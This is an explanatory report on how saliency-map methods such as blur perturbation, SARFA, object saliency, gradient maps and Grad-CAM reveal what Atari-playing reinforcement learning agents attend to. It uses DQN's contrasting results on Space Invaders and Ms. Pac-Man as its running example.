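# What Atari-playing agents attend to on the screen, and why they succeed at some games and fail at others

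## The agents, the games and the gap in scores

The Atari 2600 is a home video-game console from 1977. Since the early 2010s, its games have been a standard test for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The trained network, or agent, receives the picture on the screen and chooses joystick moves. During training it also receives changes in the score, but nobody tells it what a ghost or a bomb is. Researchers draw saliency maps to find out which parts of the picture an agent depends on. These maps show how much each region of the screen influences the agent's output. Researchers can use them to investigate why an agent that beats people at one game does badly at another. The best-known pair of such games is Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man.

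### From the screen to the joystick

Both results come from the deep Q-network, or DQN. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced it, and *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) gave it its standard form.

The console outputs a colour picture of 210 × 160 pixels 60 times a second. For each pixel, DQN's preprocessing first takes the higher value from the current frame and the one before it, because the console draws some objects only on alternate frames and they would otherwise flicker. It then removes the colour, shrinks the picture to 84 × 84, and stacks the four most recent pictures into one block. The pictures are stacked because a single still does not show which way a bomb or a ghost is heading, while several in a row give an approximate velocity, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.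 The agent picks an action on every fourth frame and the console repeats it in between, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second.

A convolutional network processes the block. Its filters are small grids of learned weights that slide across the image and respond to the same pattern wherever it appears. DQN has three layers of these filters, and the third outputs a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell summarises a patch 36 pixels wide (calculated from the filter sizes and step lengths). The next layer has 512 units, each of which takes input from every cell. From that layer on, no unit corresponds to a particular place on the screen, so a separate method is needed to work out which places mattered.

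At the far end the network has one output for each action the game allows. Each output is a Q-value, the agent's estimate of the future reward it will collect if it takes that action now. Reward here means the change in the game score at each step. Future reward counts for less than immediate reward, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

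Mnih and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99 for every game. At 15 decisions a second, a reward five seconds away counts for less than half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 20 seconds away counts for about 5% as much.

A state's value is the estimated future reward from that state, whatever action comes next. In Space Invaders, Mnih and colleagues found that DQN gave high values to screens full of aliens and to nearly empty ones, because shooting the last alien brings a new screenful. It gave lower values to half-cleared screens.

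An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. DQN takes the action with the highest Q-value, except for a small chance of a random move (5% in the 2015 tests). Other agents output a policy directly, including those that Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained for the maps in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Their agents produce a raw score, called a logit, for every action, plus one extra number for the value. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. These agents also take in one 80 × 80 grey frame at a time instead of a stack, and use a recurrent layer, a part of the network that carries information from one frame to the next. A map of the current frame therefore leaves out the information carried over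 from earlier frames.

DQN learns by making its own estimates agree with one another. After each move it has a reward $r$ and a new screen $s'$, and training nudges the old Q-value toward a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The target is the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next move. An older copy of the network, refreshed at intervals, computes it, because training tends to become unstable when the target shifts with every update. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the agent learns poorly from them in order. It therefore stores its experience in a replay buffer, a memory of the last million frames, and trains on random batches from it. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance deteriorated severely without the replay buffer.

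In the 2015 recipe, Mnih and colleagues also counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1 during training, so that the same settings would work whether a game awards points in ones or in thousands. They acknowledged that this prevents the agent from telling a big reward from a small one. The test results still use the game's real scores.

Most studies of saliency maps use one of a handful of training algorithms:

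- DQN learns a Q-value for each action, from a replay buffer, as above.
- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) learns a policy and a value together from many copies of the game running in parallel, and A2C is the version that waits for all the copies before each update.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also learns a policy and a value, but limits how far one update can move the policy.
- Rainbow, from *Rainbow* (2017), is DQN with six later improvements put together.

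The famous scores belong to DQN, but Greydanus and colleagues drew their maps from A3C agents, and Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, drew most of theirs from PPO agents. Their findings may not hold for DQN. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared DQN, another DQN variant, A2C and PPO on both games and found that attention differed between algorithms.

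### Two games

In Space Invaders, the player slides a cannon left and right along the bottom of the screen and fires upward at a block of aliens. The block moves sideways, drops a step each time it reaches an edge, and speeds up as the player shoots aliens. The aliens drop bombs, a few shields give cover until shots wear them away, and a bonus ship sometimes crosses the top. The player loses a life when a bomb hits the cannon, and the game ends if the aliens reach the ground. The player has to watch for bombs directly above the cannon, the aliens within reach of a shot, and how low the block has come. Most of the danger comes from above, and the player dodges it by moving left or right.

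In Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers Ms. Pac-Man through a maze to eat the pellets in its corridors. Four ghosts roam the same corridors, and she loses a life if she touches one. Four of the pellets are power pills, which turn the ghosts blue for a few seconds and let her eat them. When she clears the maze, the next one begins. The player must keep track of where each ghost is and which way it is going, whether it is edible and for how much longer, which corridors ahead are still open, and where the remaining pellets and pills are. Ghosts can come from any side, and a corridor that is safe now may have a ghost at each end two seconds later.

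The games also award points differently. A pellet is worth 10 points, and successive ghosts eaten on a single power pill are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Clipping reduces each of these rewards to 1. In Space Invaders, an alien's value also depends on its row, but the range is far narrower.

Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders differ only modestly in their number of joystick moves. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang et al., 2015) lists the number of moves for 57 games, with nine for Ms. Pac-Man and six for Space Invaders. DQN did well at plenty of games with 18 moves.

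### The 2015 scores

A thousand points means something different in each game, so researchers rescale. The human-normalised score sets random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

The human in Mnih and colleagues' comparison was a professional games tester, who had about two hours of practice on each game and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes, with the sound off. DQN had about 38 days' worth of play on each game. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, reprint the raw scores. For Space Invaders the sum is

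$$100 \times \frac{1{,}975.5 - 148.0}{1{,}652.3 - 148.0} \approx 121.5\%$$

and for Ms. Pac-Man

$$100 \times \frac{2{,}311.0 - 307.3}{15{,}693.4 - 307.3} \approx 13.0\%.$$

The same network design, with the same settings, scored a fifth higher than the tester at one game. At Ms. Pac-Man, its margin over random play was about an eighth of the tester's.

DQN reached at least 75% of the human score, the level that Mnih and colleagues counted as broadly human, on 29 of the 49 games. Ms. Pac-Man ranked sixth from the bottom, and Montezuma's Revenge ranked last, with a score of zero. That zero is fairly easy to explain, because the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, so trial and error gives the agent almost nothing to learn from. A lack of feedback can't explain the poor result in Ms. Pac-Man, where the first pellet is a step away and the player earns points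 constantly.

The size of the gap depends on which human score is used. The tester's 15,693 points are a high standard, and other papers used different ones. Wang and colleagues list a human score of only 6,951.6, although *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) records that their scores are for 30 minutes of play rather than five. A lower score from a longer game suggests a different tester, or at least a different way of measuring. Measured against that score, DQN's 2,311 points would come to about 30%.

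An agent could also do well by memorising moves. Atari games are deterministic, so a fixed sequence of moves from a fixed start always has the same outcome, and the 2015 tests varied the start only by having the agent wait for up to 30 steps. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore also give results for games that begin from 100 positions taken from a human expert's play. They take the DQN scores for this test from an earlier paper by Nair and colleagues.

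| Test | Game | Random | Human | DQN | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mnih and colleagues, 5 minutes | Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,652.3 | 1,975.5 | 121.5% |
| Mnih and colleagues, 5 minutes | Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 15,693.4 | 2,311.0 | 13.0% |
| Van Hasselt and colleagues, human starts, 30 minutes | Space Invaders | 182.6 | 1,464.9 | 1,449.7 | 98.8% |
| Van Hasselt and colleagues, human starts, 30 minutes | Ms. Pac-Man | 197.8 | 15,375.0 | 763.5 | 3.7% |
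| Wang and colleagues, 30 minutes | Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 1,692.3 | 101.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, 30 minutes | Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 3,085.6 | 41.8% |

The percentages in the bottom two rows are calculated from Wang and colleagues' raw scores. The size of the gap depends on who the human is and where the game starts, so the 13% figure deserves less weight than it usually gets. But in all three tests, DQN roughly matches or beats the human at Space Invaders and is well behind at Ms. Pac-Man. Unfamiliar starting positions also hurt its performance much more in Ms. Pac-Man than in Space Invaders.

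Mnih and colleagues chose DQN's settings through an informal search on five games that included Space Invaders but not Ms. Pac-Man, which tilts the comparison in favor of Space Invaders. This probably explains little of the gap, since Seaquest was also among the five and DQN reached only 26% there.

Later agents passed the tester at Ms. Pac-Man too. Human-normalised scores are still in use, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports them over 57 games. The 2015 result still raises an interesting question about why the agent fell short. It may never have learned to attend to the ghosts, or it may have taken proper account of them and chosen badly anyway. These problems need different fixes, and we can't tell from the score alone which one the agent had.

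### What "attention" means

Testing the first guess requires some care with the word, because the literature uses it for several things that can come apart.

In most work on saliency maps, an agent attends to a region if changing that region would change the agent's output. In this report, "attention" means this measured influence unless otherwise stated, and it implies nothing about experience. It also depends on which output the researcher picks. Greydanus and colleagues draw one map for the policy and another for the value, and the two often highlight different regions.

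Some networks contain an attention layer, which gives each screen location a weight before the agent decides. These weights are easy to read, but only agents with such a layer have them. Guo and colleagues point out that adding an attention layer to an existing design means changing the network and retraining it. A large weight also doesn't guarantee that a location influences the decision, since the layer might put a large weight on the score display, for example, and later layers might not use it.

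In this field, human attention nearly always means gaze, which is where an eye tracker records a player looking. Psychologists call this overt attention. People also keep track of things they aren't looking at, which is called covert attention, and an eye tracker misses it. For example, a player can stare at one ghost while well aware of another. Guo and colleagues therefore treat a look at something as good evidence that it matters, but don't treat the lack of a look as evidence that it doesn't. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that no true label exists for covert attention or for the features a decision depends on. So when an agent's map disagrees with a person's gaze, the agent isn't necessarily wrong.

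Beylier and colleagues sort the methods for measuring influence into three groups. Perturbation methods alter a patch of the image, for instance by blurring it, and record how much the output changes. Gradient methods use calculus to find how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes an output score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it up until every input pixel has a share.

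## Making a map by blurring or hiding parts of the screen

Perturbation methods alter part of the screen and measure how the network's output changes. They need only the network's inputs and outputs, so they work on any agent without adjustment, as Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. Greydanus and colleagues perturbed the screen with a small blur, and several later methods borrow their procedure or try to fix a problem with it.

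### The blur method

The procedure starts with a blurred copy of the current 80 × 80 frame, in which every pixel is a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped curve, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Next comes a mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1. The mask is highest at a chosen point $(i, j)$ and falls away on all sides, again as a Gaussian but with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. It sets how much of the blurred copy to mix into the original frame at each pixel:

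$$I'_t = I_t + M_{ij} \odot (B_t - I_t)$$

Here $I_t$ is the frame at time $t$, $B_t$ is its blurred copy, $M_{ij}$ is the mask centred on $(i, j)$, and $\odot$ multiplies two grids pixel by pixel. The result, $I'_t$, is the original frame with one blurred spot. The mask falls to about 61% of its peak strength five pixels from its centre and about 14% at ten pixels.

The smudged frame then goes through the network in place of the real one, while everything the agent has carried over from earlier frames stays as it was. The score for that point is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits:

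$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2} \left\| \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\|^2$$

In this formula $\pi_u$ is the list of logits, $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the last frame smudged. The value gets its own score in the same way:

$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2} \left( V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t}) \right)^2$$

Each pass through the network produces both the logits and the value, so both maps can use the same passes. Greydanus and colleagues repeat the test at every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 passes on smudged frames, plus one on the clean frame. Testing every pixel would take 6,400 smudged frames. They then enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the game screen and lay it over the picture, usually in blue for the policy and red for the value.

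In the notebook that accompanies their code, Greydanus and colleagues multiply the policy scores by a "fudge factor" of 200 and the value scores by 100 before drawing them, so the brightness of the two colours isn't comparable. A strong blue next to a faint red doesn't mean a region matters more to the policy than to the value.

They chose a blur because the simplest alternative, covering part of the picture with a grey square, adds information as well as removing it. The square has a colour and edges of its own, and in their example it might make an image classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. A blur adds less information. In Pong, blurring the ball spreads its pixels out and leaves the agent less certain where the ball is.

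The blur affects small objects more than large ones. With a standard deviation of 3 pixels, it leaves a single bright pixel with less than 2% of its contrast against the background, so it practically erases a pellet-sized dot. The centre of a 5-pixel square keeps about a third of its contrast, and the middle of a 20-pixel block keeps nearly all of it (calculated from the width of the blur). A low score in the middle of a large object may therefore only mean that the blur hardly changed anything there.

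Blurring can also miss information the agent holds in memory, which Greydanus calls a major limitation in a post about the work. If an agent carries a ghost's position over from the previous frame, blurring the ghost in one frame would have little effect, even though the agent takes full account of it. As a first look at memory, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the agent's memory vector by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. They found no clear pattern in Space Invaders. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, but they warn that the agent may be more sensitive to *any* disturbance at such moments, so the test doesn't single out memory.

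DQN has no memory of this kind, but its input is a stack of four pictures, so the researcher has to choose which of them to blur. Blurring a ghost in only the newest picture leaves three sharp copies of it in the stack. Blurring it in all four removes both its position and its direction of travel, so the researcher can't tell from the score which one the agent was using.

### A high score for a change that makes no difference

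Take an agent with three actions and logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. A smudge over some region changes them to 1.2, 1.4 and 0.5. The score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left( 0.8^2 + 0.4^2 + 0^2 \right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.64 + 0.16) = 0.40.$$

This smudge changed the agent's most likely action from the first to the second. Softmax turns the original logits into probabilities of about 63%, 23% and 14%, and the new logits into about 37%, 45% and 18%.

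Now suppose that a smudge somewhere else raises every logit by 1, to 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5. The score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left( 1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 \right) = 1.5,$$

nearly four times as high. But the probabilities are exactly what they were before, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The second region would be much the brighter of the two on the map, even though smudging it has no effect on the agent's choice.

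Scoring the probabilities instead of the logits would remove this problem, but Greydanus and colleagues preferred logits because they gave sharper maps. Probabilities also barely change when an agent is already nearly certain. If blurring a region changes the logits from 10, 2 and 1 to 7, 2 and 1, the probability of the first action only falls from 99.95% to 99.09%, while the logit score is 4.5. A map of probabilities would leave that region almost dark, although it supplied much of the agent's confidence.

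DQN's outputs are Q-values. A rise in all of them means that the agent predicts more reward whatever it does, but this doesn't help explain why the agent went left rather than right.

### Scoring only what bears on the chosen move

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) tries to fix this problem and illustrates it with a chess position. The chess program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to a square where it traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes all of White's moves much worse, so a method that adds up every change marks the queen as important. One of Black's pawns gets a high score for a different reason. Removing it makes another bishop move more attractive, although the pawn has nothing to do with the move Stockfish played.

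Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), has one term for each of these cases. The first term uses a softmax over the Q-values to measure how strongly the agent favours its chosen action $\hat{a}$. With $Q_a$ as shorthand for the Q-value of action $a$ in state $s$, the formula is

$$p = \frac{e^{Q_{\hat{a}}}}{\sum_a e^{Q_a}}, \qquad \Delta p = p - p'$$

where $p'$ is the same quantity for the perturbed state. If every action gets better or worse by the same amount, $\Delta p$ is zero. Puri and colleagues call this property specificity.

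The second term, for relevance, leaves out the chosen action and looks at how the others stand relative to one another:

$$u_a = \frac{e^{Q_a}}{\sum_{b \neq \hat{a}} e^{Q_b}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, compares these shares before the perturbation, $u_a$, with the shares after it, $u'_a$:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat{a}} u'_a \ln \frac{u'_a}{u_a}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

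If the other actions keep their relative standing, $K$ is 1, and it falls toward 0 as the perturbation reshuffles them. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low whenever either of them is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The table below applies three scoring rules to the same made-up numbers. The agent starts with action scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 and chooses the first action. The middle column shows the drop in the chosen action's score, and the object maps described later are based on this drop.

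| Action scores after the change | Half the squared change | Drop in the chosen action's score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.4, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 | 1.50 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2.0, 1.0, 3.0 | 3.13 | 0 | 0.48 |

SARFA gives the uniform rise in the second row a score of zero, as intended. The third row resembles the case of the pawn, since the chosen action keeps its score and a rival overtakes it. The relevance term is supposed to mark such changes down, but it lowers the score only from 0.55 to 0.48, which is still higher than the first row's. If all the rivals had risen by the same amount, their standing relative to one another would not have changed and there would have been no penalty. The divergence becomes large only when a rival climbs from a tiny share of the remaining probability. That can easily happen among the dozens of legal moves in a chess position, but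 it is less likely among the six actions of Space Invaders.

SARFA's harmonic mean only makes sense when $\Delta p$ is positive, so the map shows what supports the chosen move and leaves out what counts against it. The map also depends on the scale of the Q-values, because softmax exponentiates them: multiplying them all by ten would change the map, although the agent would play exactly the same.

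Most of the evidence for SARFA comes from chess. Puri and colleagues gave 40 players, rated 1600 to 2000, a set of 15 puzzles with or without a saliency map of the solution:

| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' scoring | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Drop in the chosen action's Q-value | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

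Players did worse with either of the two older kinds of map than with no map. The paper's text describes the last kind as marginally better than no map, which doesn't match its figures. In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores separated those pieces from the rest with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing a random piece that the experts considered unimportant did not change this figure.

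These are good results for a teaching aid, but as Huber and colleagues observe, a map can agree with human experts without being faithful to the agent, which might have picked the move for other reasons. For Atari, Puri and colleagues offer only example frames from Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, made with the 2018 study's agents and blur. The SARFA maps in these frames are more tightly focused and so easier to read, but they could still be wrong about what the agent attends to.

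### Hiding whole objects

A blur on a fixed grid may cover half a ghost and several pellets at once. Iyer, Li and colleagues, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, hide one complete object at a time instead. They find the objects by template matching, which slides a small picture of a ghost or a pellet across the screen and looks for places where it fits. They then paint over an object with the background colour, run the network again, and record the difference in the Q-value of the chosen action:

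$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

where $s_o$ is the screen without the object. A positive $w$ means that the object raises the reward the agent expects from its move, and a negative $w$ means that the object lowers it. Squared scores lose this information. On a map made with the blur method, a ghost that repels the agent and a pellet that attracts it can look identical.

Iyer and colleagues say that mapping a screen with $k$ objects takes $2k$ passes through the network, but $k + 1$ are enough, since the unaltered screen only needs to go through once. Either way, mapping a screen with a dozen objects takes far fewer passes than blurring it in 256 places.

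Suppose an agent in Ms. Pac-Man goes right, and the Q-value of that move rises from 12 to 15 when the researcher paints over a ghost. Then $w$ is −3, and the ghost counts as a bad object. But the ghost may have had nothing to do with the choice of direction, because removing it might have raised the Q-values of all four directions by 3. Puri and colleagues raise this objection to the method, and the second row of the first table gives a numerical example. Computing $w$ for every action would help. If the ghost lowers the value of going right by 3 but the value of going left by 9, it is part of the reason the agent went right.

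*Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sycara and Iyer, 2017) introduced the idea, along with a new kind of agent that receives the positions of objects as extra input. Iyer and colleagues used an agent of this kind to test whether people could use the maps. They showed 40 participants short clips of Ms. Pac-Man. When participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to the clip they had just watched, they were right 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and they improved from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second. When they predicted the agent's next move, participants who saw maps were right 58.0% of the time and those who saw ordinary screenshots were right 56.5% of the time, which isn't a significant difference.

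The results differed widely between some clips. In one, the agent could turn left toward a cherry or continue down toward some pellets. Of the people shown screenshots, 75% expected it to go for the cherry, as a person might, while 60% of those shown maps correctly expected it to go down. The maps seem most useful when the agent doesn't do what a human player would, which is also when researchers most need an explanation.

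Sundar (2018), in *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, extended the method to work without templates by automatically grouping neighbouring pixels of similar brightness into objects. Sundar's version fills the hole left by a removed object by inpainting, working inward from the edge and giving each pixel a weighted average of the known pixels nearby. It also reverses the subtraction, to $Q(s_o,a) - Q(s,a)$, so a negative number marks an object that supports the move.

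To argue that objects are the right unit, Sundar added screen noise designed to change the agent's action, then reduced the amount allowed. In frames from Freeway and Space Invaders, the remaining noise fell only on objects. This is decent evidence for games with a plain background. The background matters more in a maze, because the walls determine where Ms. Pac-Man can go. But anything the software doesn't pick out as an object gets no score.

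One of Sundar's examples from Ms. Pac-Man also supports Puri and colleagues' objection. The agent moves left, and the map marks the pellets above and to the left of it as support for that move, along with a row of pellets below and to the right. Sundar attributes this to the agent having two good routes nearby. A Q-value includes rewards the agent expects to collect later, so a pellet it will come back for also raises the value of moving away from it now.

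### What to put in the gap

Every method has to replace the hidden pixels with something. Huber and colleagues note that a black patch comes close to deleting an object in most Atari games, because their backgrounds are nearly black. In Ms. Pac-Man the corridors are blue, so a black patch there adds a new dark shape. Filling the area with the background colour avoids this. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several fillings in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* and found that the background colour worked best for their own method.

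Even cleanly removing an object can produce a screen that never occurs in the game. Puri and colleagues give the example of Pong without a paddle, and in chess they had to prevent their program from removing the kings. The network has never trained on such screens, so its output may change a lot because the screen is unfamiliar rather than because it normally relies on the missing object. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) rejects perturbation for chess because there is no obvious way to change a position slightly and keep it close to real ones.

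In Ms. Pac-Man, the risk of creating an unusual screen depends on which object is hidden. Pellets disappear all the time in normal play, so a screen with one fewer is ordinary. Hiding Ms. Pac-Man herself creates an unusual screen, which makes a high saliency score for her harder to interpret.

No single way of filling in the hidden parts of the screen is reliable for every purpose. Huber and colleagues found that a map made with one filling, including blurring, can do badly when checked with another. In effect, each map shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of change to the screen. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the advice to work out first which kind of change suits the task.

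### Testing regions one at a time or together

Suppose Ms. Pac-Man is in a corridor with two ghosts ahead of her, and either one alone would make the agent turn back. Hiding one ghost at a time doesn't change the agent's move, because the other ghost is still there. Both ghosts therefore get a score near zero, although together they determine the move. Larger patches would catch some of these cases, but they would also blur several unrelated objects at once, making it harder to tell which mattered.

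Two methods from image recognition get round this by hiding several regions together. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, deletes different combinations of them, and fits a simple weighted model that predicts the agent's output from the patches that remain. RISE multiplies the picture by $N$ random masks $M_i$, each made from a coarse grid in which a cell stays visible with probability $p$. The score of a pixel $\lambda$ is roughly the average Q-value over the masks that left it visible:

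$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{pN} \sum_{i=1}^{N} q(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $q$ is the Q-value of the action the agent chose on the full screen. Both methods need many passes, and random masks produce some strange screens.

Zuo and colleagues instead train a second network, VisionMask, to make the map. For each possible action, it learns to mark the part of the screen that, shown alone, should make the agent choose that action. The rest of the screen, shown alone, should leave the agent with no preference, and another training term keeps the marked area small. On Seaquest, VisionMask scored 99.6% on their accuracy measure, against 44.6% for maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method. The comparison is tilted in VisionMask's favor because it is trained to find pixels that are sufficient for the action, while a blur map only records the effect of blurring one small region at a time.

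### The move or the situation

With an A3C agent, a researcher can choose between a map of the policy and a map of the value. DQN has no such switch, since each Q-value combines the two:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of the state and $A(s,a)$, the advantage, is how much better or worse the action is than the state's value. A map of a single Q-value therefore mixes what makes the situation good with what makes the move good. Huber and colleagues came across a clear case of this in the score display. Most of the methods they tried regularly highlighted it, and SARFA never did in the maps they looked at. The score is a good clue to how the game is going, so it makes sense for it to affect the value. Someone who took a Q-value map for an explanation of the move might conclude that the agent steers by the scoreboard.

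### Things that are not on the screen

Players also act on what is missing. A corridor in Ms. Pac-Man is a good escape route because it has no ghost in it, and in chess an empty line of squares can be the main reason for a move. Methods that remove information can't detect that an empty area matters. Blurring an area of uniform colour changes nothing, so the score there is exactly zero however important the area is, and object saliency has no object there to paint over. Puri and colleagues list this among SARFA's limitations and propose perturbations that add something, such as a chess piece on an empty square.

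The equivalent in Ms. Pac-Man would be to paint a ghost into the empty corridor and see whether the agent still chooses to go there. Without such a test, we can't tell from a dark corridor on the map whether the agent went in because the way was clear or would have gone in anyway.

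## Making a map by tracing the decision back through the network

The blur method takes hundreds of passes because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs. A researcher who has the network's weights can instead start at the Q-value and work backward to the pixels, usually in a single pass, because every step between them is simple arithmetic. Gradient maps, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all do this, but they carry different quantities back.

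### The gradient map

A gradient map shows how much the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. For an output $y$ and a pixel $x_i$, this is the derivative

$$M_i = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

where $y$ can be a Q-value, a logit or the value. If the derivative is 0.5, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.005. The derivatives for all the pixels together are the output's gradient. With several outputs, the table that holds one gradient for each is called the Jacobian.

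Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains the network, also computes this gradient. It works back from the output layer by layer, multiplying derivatives. In training, it finds a derivative for every weight, which shows how to adjust that weight. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the pixels. One forward pass and one backward pass give a number for each of the 28,224 pixels in DQN's stack of four pictures, so the newest picture has its own values, separate from those of the older three.

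Researchers often drop the derivatives' minus signs before drawing the map. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball that produces positive derivatives when it is white on a dark background and negative ones when it is dark on a bright background, although it matters equally in both pictures.

### The road and the cars in Enduro

One early use of gradient maps on Atari agents appears in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The network in that paper splits into two streams after its convolutional layers. One stream estimates the value of the state, and the other produces a raw advantage for each of the $N$ actions. The network then puts them back together:

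$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \left( A(s,a) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a'} A(s,a') \right)$$

Because the value and the advantages are separate outputs here, Wang and colleagues could draw a gradient map for each stream.

Enduro is a racing game in which the player overtakes other cars and tries not to hit them. The maps show that the value stream was sensitive to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score. The advantage stream responded to very little while the road ahead was clear, when steering hardly matters. When a car was immediately in front, it stood out on the advantage stream's map. This division makes sense because a car on the horizon affects how the race will go but gives the agent no reason to swerve yet.

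The published picture covers only two moments of one game. The advantage map can also mislead, because it uses the raw advantage of the best action, before the network subtracts the average across actions. A region that raised all the raw advantages equally would be bright on the map, even though the subtraction cancels its effect on every Q-value.

The same paper gives a good reason to make separate maps. In Seaquest, the best and second-best Q-values of an agent without the two streams differed by only about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. A map of a single Q-value could therefore show almost entirely what affects the value of the situation, and little about why the agent prefers one action to another.

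### Noise and saturation

Gradient maps take little compute, but they are usually speckled with bright pixels that seem unrelated to the picture. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckles come from fluctuations in the derivatives. When they changed a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, the image classifier still labelled it correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied greatly. Most units in such networks, and in DQN, output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU, so the slope jumps each time a unit switches on or off.

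Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to $n$ copies of the picture, makes a gradient map of each copy, and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_m), \qquad \epsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They found that noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, and that averaging more than 50 copies changed the maps little. They judged this by eye, because nobody has a correct map to compare with. Averaging clearly makes the maps easier to read, but the evidence that it makes them more accurate is weaker.

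Some of the leftover noise comes from SmoothGrad itself. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that SmoothGrad produces copies with pixel values outside the valid range, and that this accounts for as much as 12.62% of a map. Atari screens should be especially prone to the problem because so much of the background is black. The added noise pushes a black pixel below zero about half the time, and the agent was never trained on such values.

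Averaging doesn't reliably fix saturation, the other weakness of gradients. Suppose a group of units responds to ghosts, and its combined output stops rising once the evidence for a ghost is strong enough. Slightly dimming a ghost in plain view then doesn't change the output, so the derivative is zero and the ghost is dark on the map, even though deleting it could change the agent's move.

### Grad-CAM

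Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, avoids pixel noise by stopping the backward pass early. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop at the last convolutional layer, which responds to fairly complex patterns but still keeps track of where they are. In DQN, this layer has 64 filters, and each produces its own 7 × 7 grid of activations, called a feature map. The method then works as follows:

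1. Run the screen through the network and pick the score $y^a$ of one action.
2. Compute the derivative of that score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the derivatives over the $Z$ cells of each feature map $A^k$, which gives the map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^a = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^a}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

4. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative results to zero:

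$$L^a = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^a A^k \right)$$

5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the screen and lay it over the picture.

If two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where their activations are 4 and 1 scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell where the activations are 0 and 5 scores −1. The method changes negative scores to zero, so the finished map shows only evidence in favor of the action.

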